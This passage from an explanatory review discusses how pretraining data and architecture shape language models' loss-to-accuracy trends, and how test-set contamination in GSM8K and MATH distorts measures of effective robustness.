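| Mamba | The Pile | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.51 | 4.14 | 4.70 |
| Llama | The Pile | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.46 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.31 | 2.94 | 5.04 | 3.73 | 4.75 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.29 | 2.95 | 5.33 | 3.76 | 4.78 |

Mamba and Llama models trained on the same text have similar but not identical losses. Comparing the models trained on The Pile with those trained on C4 is a better test of the data, because their losses on FineWeb-Edu are almost equal. The C4 models do better on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday common sense, and worse on MMLU, which tests academic knowledge. The two groups' average scores are nearly the same. The best data source depends on the test, as Nguyen and colleagues found for image-text data.

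*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that language models pretrained on a fixed mix of data had similar abilities when their loss was equal, even when the researchers randomised the architecture. This parallels the image results, in which changing the training images moved models off the trend and changing the architecture did not.

Some publicly released models may be exceptions. They deviated clearly from the curve for their training data, perhaps because they use the same weights to encode input words and to predict output words, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also cite work in which a model grown gradually from a smaller one had a different relationship between loss and accuracy.

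The parallel with effective robustness is also incomplete. A lower loss on the correct answer does not guarantee higher accuracy, because the model may still give a wrong answer a higher probability. One Mamba model followed the curve closely on a set of hard science questions without ever beating chance. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on how pretraining loss predicts task performance and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases. It also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

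Mayilvahanan and colleagues also had no pairs of in-distribution and shifted test sets. Their main plots used FineWeb-Edu as the reference even for models trained on other text. This could favour one source, just as using ImageNet as the reference does in comparisons with CLIP, though they report that other references led to the same conclusions. But benchmark questions may resemble one pretraining dataset more than another, so a shift in the curve can reflect familiarity with the test as well as an ability to handle unfamiliar text.

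### Fresh versions of old benchmarks

When a language model is trained on undisclosed web text, researchers often can't tell whether that text included a public test set. One solution is to write a new version of the test and compare the model's scores on the two. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. GSM1k, the new version, has 1,000 problems matched to the originals in human solve rate, number of solution steps and size of answer.

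*Excess Separability* (2026) reports that some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and that several model families showed gaps at every size. Models that gave a higher probability to the original GSM8K text tended to have larger gaps, but this accounted for only about a third of the variation in rank. The gaps could be due to memorised GSM8K problems, or to GSM1k problems being harder in some way that the matching between the two sets missed.

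*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) avoids the matching problem by keeping each GSM8K problem's wording and numbers and redefining the arithmetic operations in its solution. A test for memorised text flagged 21% to 78% of the original problems, depending on the model, and none of the rewritten ones. This is good evidence that some of GSM8K had leaked into the models' training data. The paper's conclusion that only memorisation can explain the difference is probably too strong, because solutions with redefined operations are also unlike ordinary arithmetic.

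Such leaks distort effective robustness because they raise the reference score. Suppose a model can solve 70% of the problems in either version, but memorised answers raise its score on the original to 78%. If ordinary models score the same on both versions, the trend predicts 78% on the new one, and the model's ρ is −8 points. The model would look fragile even though it solves new problems as well as any other model with 70%. A leak of the new version would raise ρ instead.

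The distortion may also grow with model size. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes small language models trained on data that contained up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a harder maths test. Their scores rose sharply at around 100 copies, and for the same number of copies, loss on the test fell proportionally more in the larger of these models. If this holds for much bigger models, a leaked reference test could make them look less robust than smaller ones trained on the same data.
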